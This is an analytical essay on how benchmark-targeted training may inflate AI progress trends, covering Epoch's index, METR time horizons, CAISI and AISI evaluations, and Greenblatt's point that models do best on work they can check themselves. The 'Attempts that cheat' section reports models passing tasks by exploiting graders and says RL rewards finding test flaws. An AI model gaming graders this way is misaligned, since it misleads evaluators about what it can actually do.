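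There are also statistical reasons to expect a large common factor. Few models have taken every benchmark, so for this analysis Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, which tends to make the scores look more alike than they are. Epoch also reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and its component benchmarks (range 0.46 to 0.96), but notes that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. A boost to scores that grew steadily at every laboratory would produce the same pattern.

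Epoch's post suggests testing the index against an uncontaminated benchmark of some unusual skill, but notes that outsiders don't know which skills are unusual for a model whose training data is secret.

Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but it scales each to the same level as the general index. They can therefore show that a particular model is stronger in mathematics than expected from its general score, but not that models in general have improved more in mathematics than in other subjects. Separate indices for benchmarks with public questions and benchmarks with secret ones would be a more direct check on leaked answers, but Epoch's documentation for the index doesn't describe any.

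### Replacing the tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes the results, replaces ageing benchmarks in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of a small number of tests. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed one and shifted the weights towards agent tasks. It moved to Terminal-Bench 2.1, the benchmark that the Tencent team used to measure T1, and to the latest version of the Tau customer-service tests. By September it had replaced the first with Terminal-Bench 4.0 and the second with AutomationBench-AA, which has a held-out test set. By then, tests with private questions or answers made up 45% of the weight, up from 40%. Artificial Analysis says its aims include preventing "gaming", making tasks more realistic and reducing saturation.

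The change lowered scores sharply. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 63. When the September version came out, the leading models, including Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.1, scored 53. Claude Opus 5 must therefore have lost at least ten points in about a month, although the model had not changed. Version 4.0 had also lowered scores, and VentureBeat reported that no top model scored above 50 when it appeared. The best score therefore rose from at most 50 to 63, then fell to 53. Joining these scores into a single trend line would make it look as if AI ability had fallen sharply.

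As with SWE-bench, the drop in scores alone does not show a boost, because the new tests were also harder. Detecting a boost would require running the same models on both versions and checking whether some lost much more than others. Artificial Analysis reported that rankings stayed largely the same after an earlier, smaller update in August, but that update mainly changed the software that grades the answers.

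Regularly replacing benchmarks limits how long a boost can build up. In the September version, coding tests made up 20% of the index. If Terminal-Bench counted as coding, a 20-point gain on it, like T1's, could have raised the whole index by at most 4 points, and only until the next version. But replacement also breaks the trend line between versions. Epoch keeps old and new benchmarks in one fit, which preserves a long trend but also keeps old boosts in it.

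The Artificial Analysis index has since reached version 5. Raschka, who writes about language models, says it gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Mistral Large 4 scores 26.0 overall, but 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. Changing the weights alone could move such a model's score by several points.

A reference page called *Epoch AI* reports that Anthropic adapted Epoch's code for its own use and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Outsiders can't build imitations of tests they have never seen, but Anthropic can see them. If its researchers use the scores to choose between training methods, the index can drift upwards in the way Erdil described. Anthropic's scores also can't be compared directly with Epoch's public ones.

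### CAISI's unpublished tests and DeepSeek V4

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does not train its own models, so it can keep tests away from every developer. It evaluated DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model from April 2026, on nine benchmarks in five fields. Two were held out: PortBench, a software engineering test that CAISI built, and the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. According to NIST, DeepSeek V4 was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested in those fields and was about eight months behind the leading American models.

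DeepSeek's own results gave a smaller gap on the benchmarks it selected for its technical report. The blog Live in the Future puts that gap at two months and treats the four-to-one ratio between the two gaps as a measure of inflated scores. It notes that CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results.

Epoch's index suggests instead that the smaller gap in DeepSeek's report probably came mainly from DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks. The index gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released on 24 April 2026, a score of 149.2. The first American model to score higher was GPT-5, released in August 2025, so the lag is about eight and a half months. This is close to CAISI's estimate, even though the index is built largely from public benchmarks. A boost across most public tests would have narrowed Epoch's gap too. The match may be partly luck, because Epoch's 90% interval for the model, 147.5 to 151.2, is consistent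 with a lag of anywhere from five to ten months.

CAISI's figure also covers all nine benchmarks, including the seven that were not held out. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* notes that the model did best in mathematics, software engineering and natural sciences. That list omits abstract reasoning, which the held-out ARC-AGI-2 puzzles test, and this would be consistent with a boost on familiar tasks. But PortBench, which tests software engineering, was also held out, and software engineering is among the model's strengths.

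Both countries' models took the same tests, so this kind of comparison can only show a difference between their boosts. To correct the trend itself, CAISI would have to give the same unpublished tests to several generations of models from one developer. Its published figures for DeepSeek V4 cover a single point in time.

The gap on Epoch's index has narrowed since then. DeepSeek's updated V4 Pro scored 155.2 in August 2026, about six months after American models first passed that level. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July, a little over four months after an American model had passed that score. Epoch cautions that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, seem to optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, so its index may understate the gap. A new round of CAISI's tests on these models would show whether the gap has also narrowed on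 tasks that their developers have never seen.

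## METR's longer and newer tasks in 2026

METR's time-horizon chart covers several generations of models, unlike CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set of tasks behind the chart, and in November it published an update with much longer tasks and some that no program can grade. If training on similar tasks had inflated the older results, the newest models' lead should have shrunk when the tasks changed.

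### More tasks from the same collection

Most of the tasks that determined METR's original time horizons took human contractors eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). For the January version, Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. The tasks it removed or revised generally had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

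All 73 additions came from HCAST, the collection that had supplied most of the original set. METR had left them out of the 2025 paper, and they had since passed its quality checks. A developer that had built training environments in the style of HCAST would have prepared its models for these tasks too. The January change could therefore reveal only a narrow kind of targeting, in which a developer imitated individual tasks among the first 170. Models trained that way should have done worse on the enlarged set.

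The recent models did better on it, and the older ones did worse.

| Model | 50% horizon, old set (minutes) | 50% horizon, enlarged set (minutes) | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +0.1 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +0.6 |
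| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +0.1 |

Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models make the trend line steeper. The doubling time measured from 2019 stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. But the doubling time measured from 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one measured from 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

Between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on METR's old task set and 6.5 times on the enlarged one. GPT-4's lower estimate on the enlarged set accounts for about four-fifths of that difference. Both estimates for GPT-4 fall between 2 and 30 minutes, the range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. In that range, a slight change in the mix of short tasks can change a horizon estimate a lot. METR thinks the new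 tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The faster trend since 2023 is therefore weak evidence of how developers trained their recent models.

METR also switched to different software for running the tests and measured the effect separately. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes with the new software, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR attributes most of the overall changes to the tasks and to chance, but differences this large make it hard to draw conclusions from a rise or fall in any one model's horizon.

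The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain because METR had usable human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the other 26. When METR later compared estimates with measured times for tasks that had both, it concluded that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length.

### The March correction

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a far longer time horizon than any earlier model. In March, METR found that a mistake in its curve fitting had lengthened its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to a fifth. The fitting procedure penalized steep curves, which made every model's curve slightly too shallow.

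A shallow curve lengthens a strong model's horizon because most of the evidence about that model comes from tasks it usually passes. With natural logarithms in METR's formula, the two horizons are related by

50% horizon = 80% horizon × 4^(1/β)

where β is the slope. Suppose the data show clearly that a model passes 80% of two-hour tasks. With a slope of 1, its 50% horizon is 8 hours. With a slope of 0.8, it is 11.3 hours. For a weak model, most of the evidence comes from tasks it usually fails, so a shallow curve shortens its 50% horizon instead. The mistake therefore tilted the whole trend upwards, as a growing boost would. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

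Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and METR's fitted curve flattens to allow for those failures. When METR recalculated the horizons as if Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, but its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. Training that made a model more reliable on short tasks could therefore lower its headline 50% horizon.

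METR also fitted about a dozen other curves to Claude Opus 4.6's results. Estimates from the reasonable ones varied by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon, and most gave a shorter 50% horizon than the official curve. When METR held out whole task families and used each curve to predict the results on them, a version with the same slope for every model predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian replicated this and used that version as their baseline.

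### Claude Opus 4.6 on public and private tasks

About 15% of the enlarged suite is public, including 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. If leaked solutions were lifting scores, removing the public tasks should shorten the horizons. When METR removed them, the 50% horizon moved by 5 to 10% in either direction for most models. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, as its horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

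The drop came almost entirely from RE-Bench. On four of its tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. When METR asked about this, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks. The high scores also seemed legitimate to METR. It noted that RE-Bench tasks require the agent to optimise a measurable result, and that Claude Opus 4.6 did particularly well on other optimisation tasks in Anthropic's own tests.

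METR took this as an illustration of how much a few tasks can matter. Environment-targeted training would also produce this pattern. A program can score every step of an optimisation task, so such tasks are easy to train on, and a developer could train heavily on similar ones without using RE-Bench itself. Better general ability in machine-learning research would produce the same pattern, though, as would a combination of the two. Whatever the cause, one group of similar tasks accounted for about three-quarters of a doubling, or roughly three months of progress at the 131-day rate. A forecaster who used only the private tasks would have found the model much less impressive.

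### Saturation

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it cannot. When a model passes almost everything, the estimate depends on a few failures. If it passed every task, no finite horizon would fit best, because a longer one would always bring the predicted success rates closer to the 100% observed.

An invented example shows how quickly the horizon estimate becomes unstable. Suppose a suite has 12 tasks at each of three lengths (4, 8 and 16 hours), and the odds of success halve each time the length doubles. If the slope is held fixed, the best-fitting horizon is the one at which the curve predicts as many successes as the model achieved.

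| Tasks passed out of 36 | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 18 | 8 hours |
| 19 | 9 hours |
| 24 | 17 hours |
| 30 | 44 hours |
| 33 | 100 hours |
| 34 | 156 hours |
| 35 | 324 hours |
| 36 | no finite estimate |

In the middle of the range, one more success adds an hour to a model's time horizon. Near the top, going from 34 to 35 successes doubles the horizon to about two working months, even though the longest task in the suite takes two working days.

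METR's task suite gives unstable measurements for models as capable as Claude Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimate for the model as 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, a difference of 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. The estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artefact. David Rein of METR warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

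In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. None of those tasks is longer than 30 hours. That summer the chart had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. METR has said of such gaps in general that it has limited capacity and publishes only estimates it can stand behind.

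Saturation also makes the boost hard to measure. The old suite could no longer gauge the abilities of the newest models, which developers had probably trained the most on long software tasks.

### Attempts that cheat

The instability also makes the estimate sensitive to how METR treats cheating. METR runs each task six times. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious attempts, and several people then review them and change the scores where needed. A few changed scores hardly affect the estimate for a weak model.

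For a strong model, the rules for scoring cheating can matter more than anything else. Suppose that, in the invented suite, a model honestly passes 28 of the 36 tasks, fails 2, and passes 6 by exploiting the grader, two at each length. Its horizon is 31 hours if the testers count those six tasks as failures, 128 hours if they drop them, and 156 hours if they count them as successes. Counting them as failures may understate what the model could have done, since it might have solved some of them honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Dropping them overstates it when models cheat mostly on tasks they cannot do.

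Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior gets past a grader, so a model with a lot of practice on automatically checkable tasks may be better at the work, better at finding flaws in the tests, or both. Only human reviewers can tell which, and METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate each model.

### Tasks as long as a working week

METR's second revision appeared on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on skills that matter for speeding up AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than any in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*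 (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article.

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information as reporting that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon of the leading models is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand and rounded. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between the two recent estimates that METR published in January, 89 days since 2024 and 131 days since 2023. It is much shorter than the seven months that Kwa and colleagues estimated for 2019 to 2025.

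The January figures offer a rough check on whether the longer tasks lowered the newest models' horizons. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the enlarged task set. GPT-6 Astra began its release 283 days after Opus 4.5 came out.

| Doubling time used to extend the line from Claude Opus 4.5 | Horizon expected in early September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | about 14 hours |
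| 131 days (trend since 2023) | about 24 hours |
| 110 days (rate reported in November) | about 32 hours |
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | about 49 hours |

A work week is about 40 hours, so GPT-6 Astra landed near the fast end. Growing from 320 minutes to 40 hours in 283 days means doubling every 97 days. "About a work week" is imprecise, but the doubling time would still be 114 days at 30 hours and 88 days at 50 hours. If the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 had been mostly a boost specific to the old tasks, longer tasks of a new kind should have brought the result back towards 14 hours or even below it, but they didn't.

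This is the best evidence from METR's work against a large boost confined to the 2025 suite, but it depends heavily on METR's estimates of how long the new tasks take. If tasks that METR believes take 40 hours really take 15, the overestimates could hide a slowdown.

Random errors in task-length estimates largely cancel across many tasks, but a shared bias would not. METR had already found one source of bias in its older suite. The tasks with the longest estimates are disproportionately those whose length someone overestimated, just as the highest scores on a noisy test tend to include some luck. METR tried to correct for this by adding noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. Its best guess was that the leading models' 50% horizons were about 30% too long, although any correction from 0 to 60% was plausible. Counting every task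 above eight hours as exactly eight reduced recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

A 30% correction would reduce 40 hours to 28, still well above 14. Task lengths would have to be overestimated almost threefold across the board to hide a complete return to the slow trend. The 40-hour figure could easily include a smaller boost of about half a doubling.

### Uncertain human times and the slope

Nine days after the update, ErnestScribbler (2026) published *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an independent reanalysis of how uncertainty in human completion times affects the chart. METR treats each task's length as known exactly. The reanalysis accounted for tasks that few people had attempted, failed attempts, and tasks that nobody had completed.

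The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%.

This fits Kwa and colleagues' 2025 argument that an error shared by all the tasks shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The one bias ErnestScribbler could not test would change the slope. Stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional. That would lower the best models' horizons and make the trend look too slow. This bias works in the opposite direction from the overestimated lengths, and ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data to check it.

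These variations change only the human side of the measurement, so they don't test the effect of training. Training on tasks similar to the benchmark's changes which tasks the models complete, and the reanalysis took those results as given.

### Old tasks, new tasks and a shared boost

Comparing results on the old and new tasks cancels out general ability and leaves the difference between the two boosts, plus any error in the new tasks' lengths. If that error is the same for every model and the doubling time is the same on both sets, the two boosts must have grown at the same rate.

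That rate could be zero. If a boost as large as the one in the earlier invented example applied only to security contests and the other task families in the old suite, the newest models' horizons would be less than a third as long on the new tasks. The trend instead continued smoothly, so it is hard to argue that developers aimed at METR's particular mix of tasks.

The boosts on METR's old and new tasks could also have grown together. Developers who buy environments for long software tasks in general could improve their models' scores on METR's future tasks without knowing what those tasks will be. The Tencent team's method, for instance, lengthened its practice tasks automatically. As long as both the old and new tasks come with a program that checks the result, such practice could raise the score on each by a similar amount, and the slopes would be equal even though the boost was growing.

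Longer tasks give METR's measurements some protection from the effects of training on similar tasks. RL needs occasional successes, so a task that takes a person a week was of little use for training until models sometimes completed such tasks. But when every model fails a task, METR can conclude only that their time horizons are shorter than the task. New tasks therefore become informative at about the same time they become trainable, so each addition protects the measurements for a limited time.

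It is also hard to compare the two sets model by model. The old suite gives no reliable horizon above 16 hours, which excludes the most recently trained models. Week-long tasks provide little information about a model that can only handle an hour's work, because it will fail them all. Only a narrow range of models, roughly from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, can be measured with any precision on both sets. The comparison would therefore miss a boost that grew quickly during the summer of 2026.

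### Work without a checkable answer

The November update's judgement tasks bear more directly on the question of a shared boost, because they are expensive to turn into training environments. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers then scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Both tasks are relevant to AI research, which requires deciding which experiments are worth running and whether arguments are sound.

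METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports, and the models were worse than people at scoring arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised how the field measures AI, welcomed the move towards more creative tests and was not surprised by the result. Naam complains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanical grading selects for clear-cut tasks, and credits METR with trying to fix this.

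A model that can do a week of programming but cannot design one useful test may have received a smaller boost from training on benchmark-like environments than that contrast suggests. Designing a good evaluation may be very hard, and judging how strict the researchers were requires knowing how many human-designed evaluations they would have accepted under the same conditions. In METR's earlier study of bug fixes, maintainers rejected almost a third of the human fixes that their own projects had already accepted.

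A more serious problem for forecasts is that a task on which every model scores zero can't show how fast models are improving. Practice on checkable work could be making the chart rise too fast, or models could be improving just as fast on judgement tasks from a lower starting point, and zeros are consistent with both. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also began near zero, and the best one had passed 60% within six months. Scoring philosophical arguments is more promising, because a model can be partly right. If METR gave the same arguments to models from 2024, 2025 and 2026, it could measure how quickly models are closing the gap with the human scorers and compare that with the 3.6 months.

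## Separate time horizons for different kinds of task

The models that METR tested in November could reportedly complete a week's worth of programming, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations the models designed useful. A single time horizon describes neither skill well. Forecasters can fit a separate trend line to each kind of task and extend the one for the work they want to predict. If practice on benchmark-like environments has helped some kinds of work more than others, the lines will diverge.

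### Software that a model can check for itself

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, divided software engineering (SWE) this way in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which gives his views as of March 2026. He singled out tasks, such as writing a faster replacement for an existing program, that are easy and cheap to check and need few ideas that aren't already on the internet.

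He put the 50% horizon on these tasks at about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, and thought a factor well above 100 was plausible. He had expected about 4. The difference between 4 and 20 is 2.3 doublings, or about ten months of progress if the horizon doubles every 131 days. For tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, he thought horizons were two to three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and the gap did not seem to be growing quickly.

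| Kind of task | Horizon relative to METR's tasks | Horizon of a model that scores 12 hours on METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to check, few new ideas | about 20 times longer | about 240 hours (six weeks of work) |
| METR's tasks | the same | 12 hours |
| Random tasks inside AI companies | 2 to 3 times shorter | 4 to 6 hours |

These multiples are judgements based on a handful of trials. Greenblatt wrote software to coordinate several agents and gave them two projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years each. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. The code was poor, and he sometimes had to tell them to keep going. On an AI research task that was also easy to check, they made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress, mostly because they were bad at finding good ideas.

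Two projects that Greenblatt chose himself are decent evidence that the horizon is long, but they are too few to distinguish a factor of 20 from a factor of 100. He estimated that the horizon of the best public models was between a month and several years.

### Training on checks and working with them

Greenblatt gives two reasons why easy checking helps. Developers can use such tasks for RL and for comparing training methods. The model can also use the checks while it works. It writes a set of tests, runs them, fixes what fails and repeats, so a bad decision early on rarely ruins the result. He sorts tasks by who can check them:

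- The model can check its own work as it goes.
- The developer can check the result automatically, but the model can't easily do so while working.
- Nobody can check the result easily.

He thinks models lose far more when they can't check their own work than they lose further when developers can't check it automatically either. Developers can train on any task they can check automatically, whether or not the model can check its own work. If he is right, ease of training explains the smaller loss, and most of the 20-fold advantage comes from self-checking. Models would keep that advantage in real use wherever they have something to test their work against.

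This allows a rough estimate of the boost from training. METR's tasks are mostly ones that only the tester can check, while much company work is hard for anyone to check. A two- to threefold gap between the time horizons for these two kinds of task is 1 to 1.6 doublings, or four to seven months of progress at the 131-day rate. Some of the gap exists because company tasks demand more background knowledge, so the part of the boost that doesn't carry over to company work is probably smaller than the full gap. If the gap is stable, as Greenblatt believed, it delays the forecast dates for company work without changing the slope of the trend.

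An experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, supports the idea that checks help models while they work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models up to 999 submissions per attempt on five benchmarks. In one condition they told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other they told it only that the answer had been saved. Feedback on correctness helped most on SWE-bench Pro, where the tests are hidden, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that the models answered without tools. Models can't reliably check their own answers on either benchmark, so the feedback may have helped by providing that check. But it also lets a model keep guessing, and the experiment doesn't show how much training contributed to the models' underlying skill.

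Greenblatt expects progress on self-checkable tasks to speed up. A model that notices and fixes all its mistakes could in principle keep working indefinitely, so beyond some point each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. He thinks judgement improves more slowly, because outside heavily trained subjects it depends mostly on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He guesses that pretraining advances two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If he is right about both, the trends for different kinds of task will diverge further.

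### The case that these tasks are easy to split up

A commenter on Greenblatt's post offered a rival explanation. Suppose a project has an unlimited supply of people, each of whom works on it for a few days before someone new takes over. To rebuild a program that comes with tests, a newcomer can pick a failing test, see how the original program behaves, write the missing piece and run the tests again. The project may need a year of labour without any one person needing a year's familiarity with it. The search for security flaws is similar, because different people can look in different places. The commenter suggested defining the horizon as the shortest stint that would let such a team finish, and thought this might be a few days or a week for Greenblatt's projects.

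Greenblatt agreed that the horizon was reasonably likely to be a few days on that definition, but said that a model able to do a week's work at a time, on projects that many copies can share, might still speed up AI research a lot. He had also assumed that running the model would cost between 1% and 100% of what a person would cost, whereas the commenter's definition allowed unlimited labour.

If the commenter is right, the long horizon is weak evidence about work that one person has to hold in their head, and more RL on checkable tasks won't necessarily extend it to such work. Greenblatt's large projects don't show whether the commenter is right, because they were both easy to check and easy to split up. Testers would need tasks that have only one of these properties.

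| | Easy to split up | Hard to split up |
|---|---|---|
| The model can check its work | rebuild a program that comes with tests | speed up one tightly connected algorithm |
| The model can't check its work | write help pages for 200 separate functions | plan a year of research |

Strong results on the algorithm and weak ones on the help pages would favour Greenblatt's explanation, and the reverse would favour the commenter's. On Greenblatt's AI research task, the nearest thing to the algorithm example, agents made about a week's progress, compared with 3 to 12 months on the software projects. This gap seems to favour the commenter's explanation, but it may also reflect the task's need for new ideas, which Greenblatt had already identified as a separate difficulty.

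Testers could also time people working in relay, with a new person each day. If a relay team finishes a three-month project in only slightly more total hours than one person, the project is easier for a model than its length suggests. To isolate the effect of training, a developer could test one model on all four kinds of task before and after RL on checkable ones. If training is the main cause of the model's advantage on checkable tasks, that advantage should grow after RL, even on those that are hard to split up.

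### Nine benchmarks, nine trends

METR had already looked for separate trends by subject in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025). Thomas Kwa estimated how long the tasks in nine existing benchmarks take people, then calculated time horizons from published scores.

| Subject | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
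| Operating websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | measured from distances between driver interventions | about 20 months |

Time horizons differed far more across kinds of task than their growth rates did. Computer use was about two years behind the leading group but was improving at a similar speed. A constant gap like this would not distort the slope of a pooled chart. The two-year lag fits the 50-fold gap in time horizons, which is 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months at four months per doubling.

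Self-driving had by far the slowest trend, and it was the only series based on actual use rather than benchmarks. A boost shared by all the benchmarks could explain the difference. But driving is also very different from programming, the data came from volunteers' reports on Teslas, and METR thought Waymo, which did not publish comparable figures, was probably far ahead of Tesla.

The method is also fragile because, where METR had only a benchmark's overall score, it had to assume how steeply success falls with task length. It used a slope of 0.6 per doubling of length, the average on its own tasks. If every task in a benchmark takes 20 minutes and a model's score rises from 50% to 90%, a slope of 0.6 implies that the horizon rises from 20 minutes to about 253, or 3.7 doublings. If the true slope is 1.2, the horizon rises only to 71 minutes, or 1.8 doublings, so the assumption would make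 progress look twice as fast as it was. METR found an error in this direction on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

Some kinds of task have no usable time horizon. Video length barely affected how well models answered questions about a video, and on a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed. METR also noted that its nine benchmarks mostly left out management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

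### Security tasks and the token budget

AISI tracks a separate trend for security, based on self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. An agent can usually check whether it has broken in, so these exercises are close to the self-checkable kind. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon for security tasks was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a one-off jump. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results. Before those two models, therefore, the security horizon was not growing faster than the horizon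 for METR's mixture of tasks, although that mixture also includes security contests.

AISI's later revision concerns its limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, which it had set so that it could compare models over time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the trend for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens. At the frontier, the higher limit raises the time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14, or 2.8 doublings. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the suite AISI described in May takes 12 hours.

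A trend measured at a low token budget can therefore be too slow, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Training on similar exercises would make the trend too fast, and AISI's trend could contain both errors. The gains from a larger budget also depend on the task. More tokens helped with code, mathematics and security, but on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can test its own work, which agrees with Greenblatt's explanation.

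In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. The two models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI called the rate of progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that it would slow.

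AISI does not use its simulated networks to estimate time horizons, so that result does not add a point to the time-horizon line. The setting was also easier than a real company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the reasons, including that there were no human defenders and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

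### What one line does to two trends

Pooling different kinds of task doesn't distort the slope of the trend if they all improve at the same rate, even when their horizons differ by a factor of 20. If the rates differ, the slope of the pooled line depends on which tasks the testers included.

Suppose a test suite has two families of tasks, self-checkable tasks and judgement tasks, and both cover the same range of lengths evenly on a logarithmic scale. Today's best model has a one-hour horizon on each. Its successors double the horizon every 3 months on the self-checkable tasks and every 9 months on the judgement tasks. These numbers are invented, but a threefold difference is at the top of the range Greenblatt guesses for pretraining.

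The pooled horizon depends on the total number of successes. With evenly spread tasks, each family's successes grow in step with the logarithm of its horizon, so the pooled growth rate is a weighted average:

pooled doublings per month = w × 1/3 + (1 − w) × 1/9

Here w is the share of tasks that are self-checkable.

| Share of self-checkable tasks | Pooled doubling time | Pooled horizon after 18 months |
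|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 months | 64 hours |
| 80% | 3.5 months | 37 hours |
| 50% | 4.5 months | 16 hours |
| 20% | 6.4 months | 7 hours |
| 0% | 9 months | 4 hours |

With an even mix of the two kinds of task, extending the pooled trend line gives a horizon of one working month (167 hours) after about 33 months. The horizon for self-checkable tasks reaches that length after 22 months, and the horizon for judgement tasks after 66. The pooled forecast is therefore 11 months too late for self-checkable tasks and almost three years too early for judgement tasks.

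Changing the mix of tasks also changes the trend, even when the models stay the same. If the testers replace some judgement tasks so that 80% of the suite is self-checkable, and then retest every model, the time horizon of the model at 18 months rises from 16 hours to 37 and the doubling time falls from 4.5 months to 3.5. A small shift of this sort could have contributed to the steeper trend that METR found when it enlarged its suite in January 2026.

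The pooled line can also slow down when neither family's progress does. If the longest tasks take 64 hours, the models will have solved nearly all the self-checkable ones after 18 months. From then on, only the judgement tasks add successes, so the pooled horizon grows at half the rate of the judgement horizon. It doubles every 18 months, while the judgement horizon doubles every 9 and the self-checkable horizon doubles faster than every 18. Adding longer tasks would remove this false slowdown.

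### What separate lines cost

A separate trend for each kind of task is based on fewer tasks. If software, machine learning and security each had a third of the 14 tasks between one and four hours in METR's original suite, one extra success in any of them would raise that kind's time horizon by about 0.4 doublings, or nearly two months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. AISI's security trend relies on only six tasks of eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tasks could no longer measure its limit.

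Separate horizons therefore have wider uncertainty intervals. *Think Fast* estimates a horizon for questions that models must answer without writing out their reasoning. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is about 3 minutes, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 62 minutes, a range of more than six doublings.

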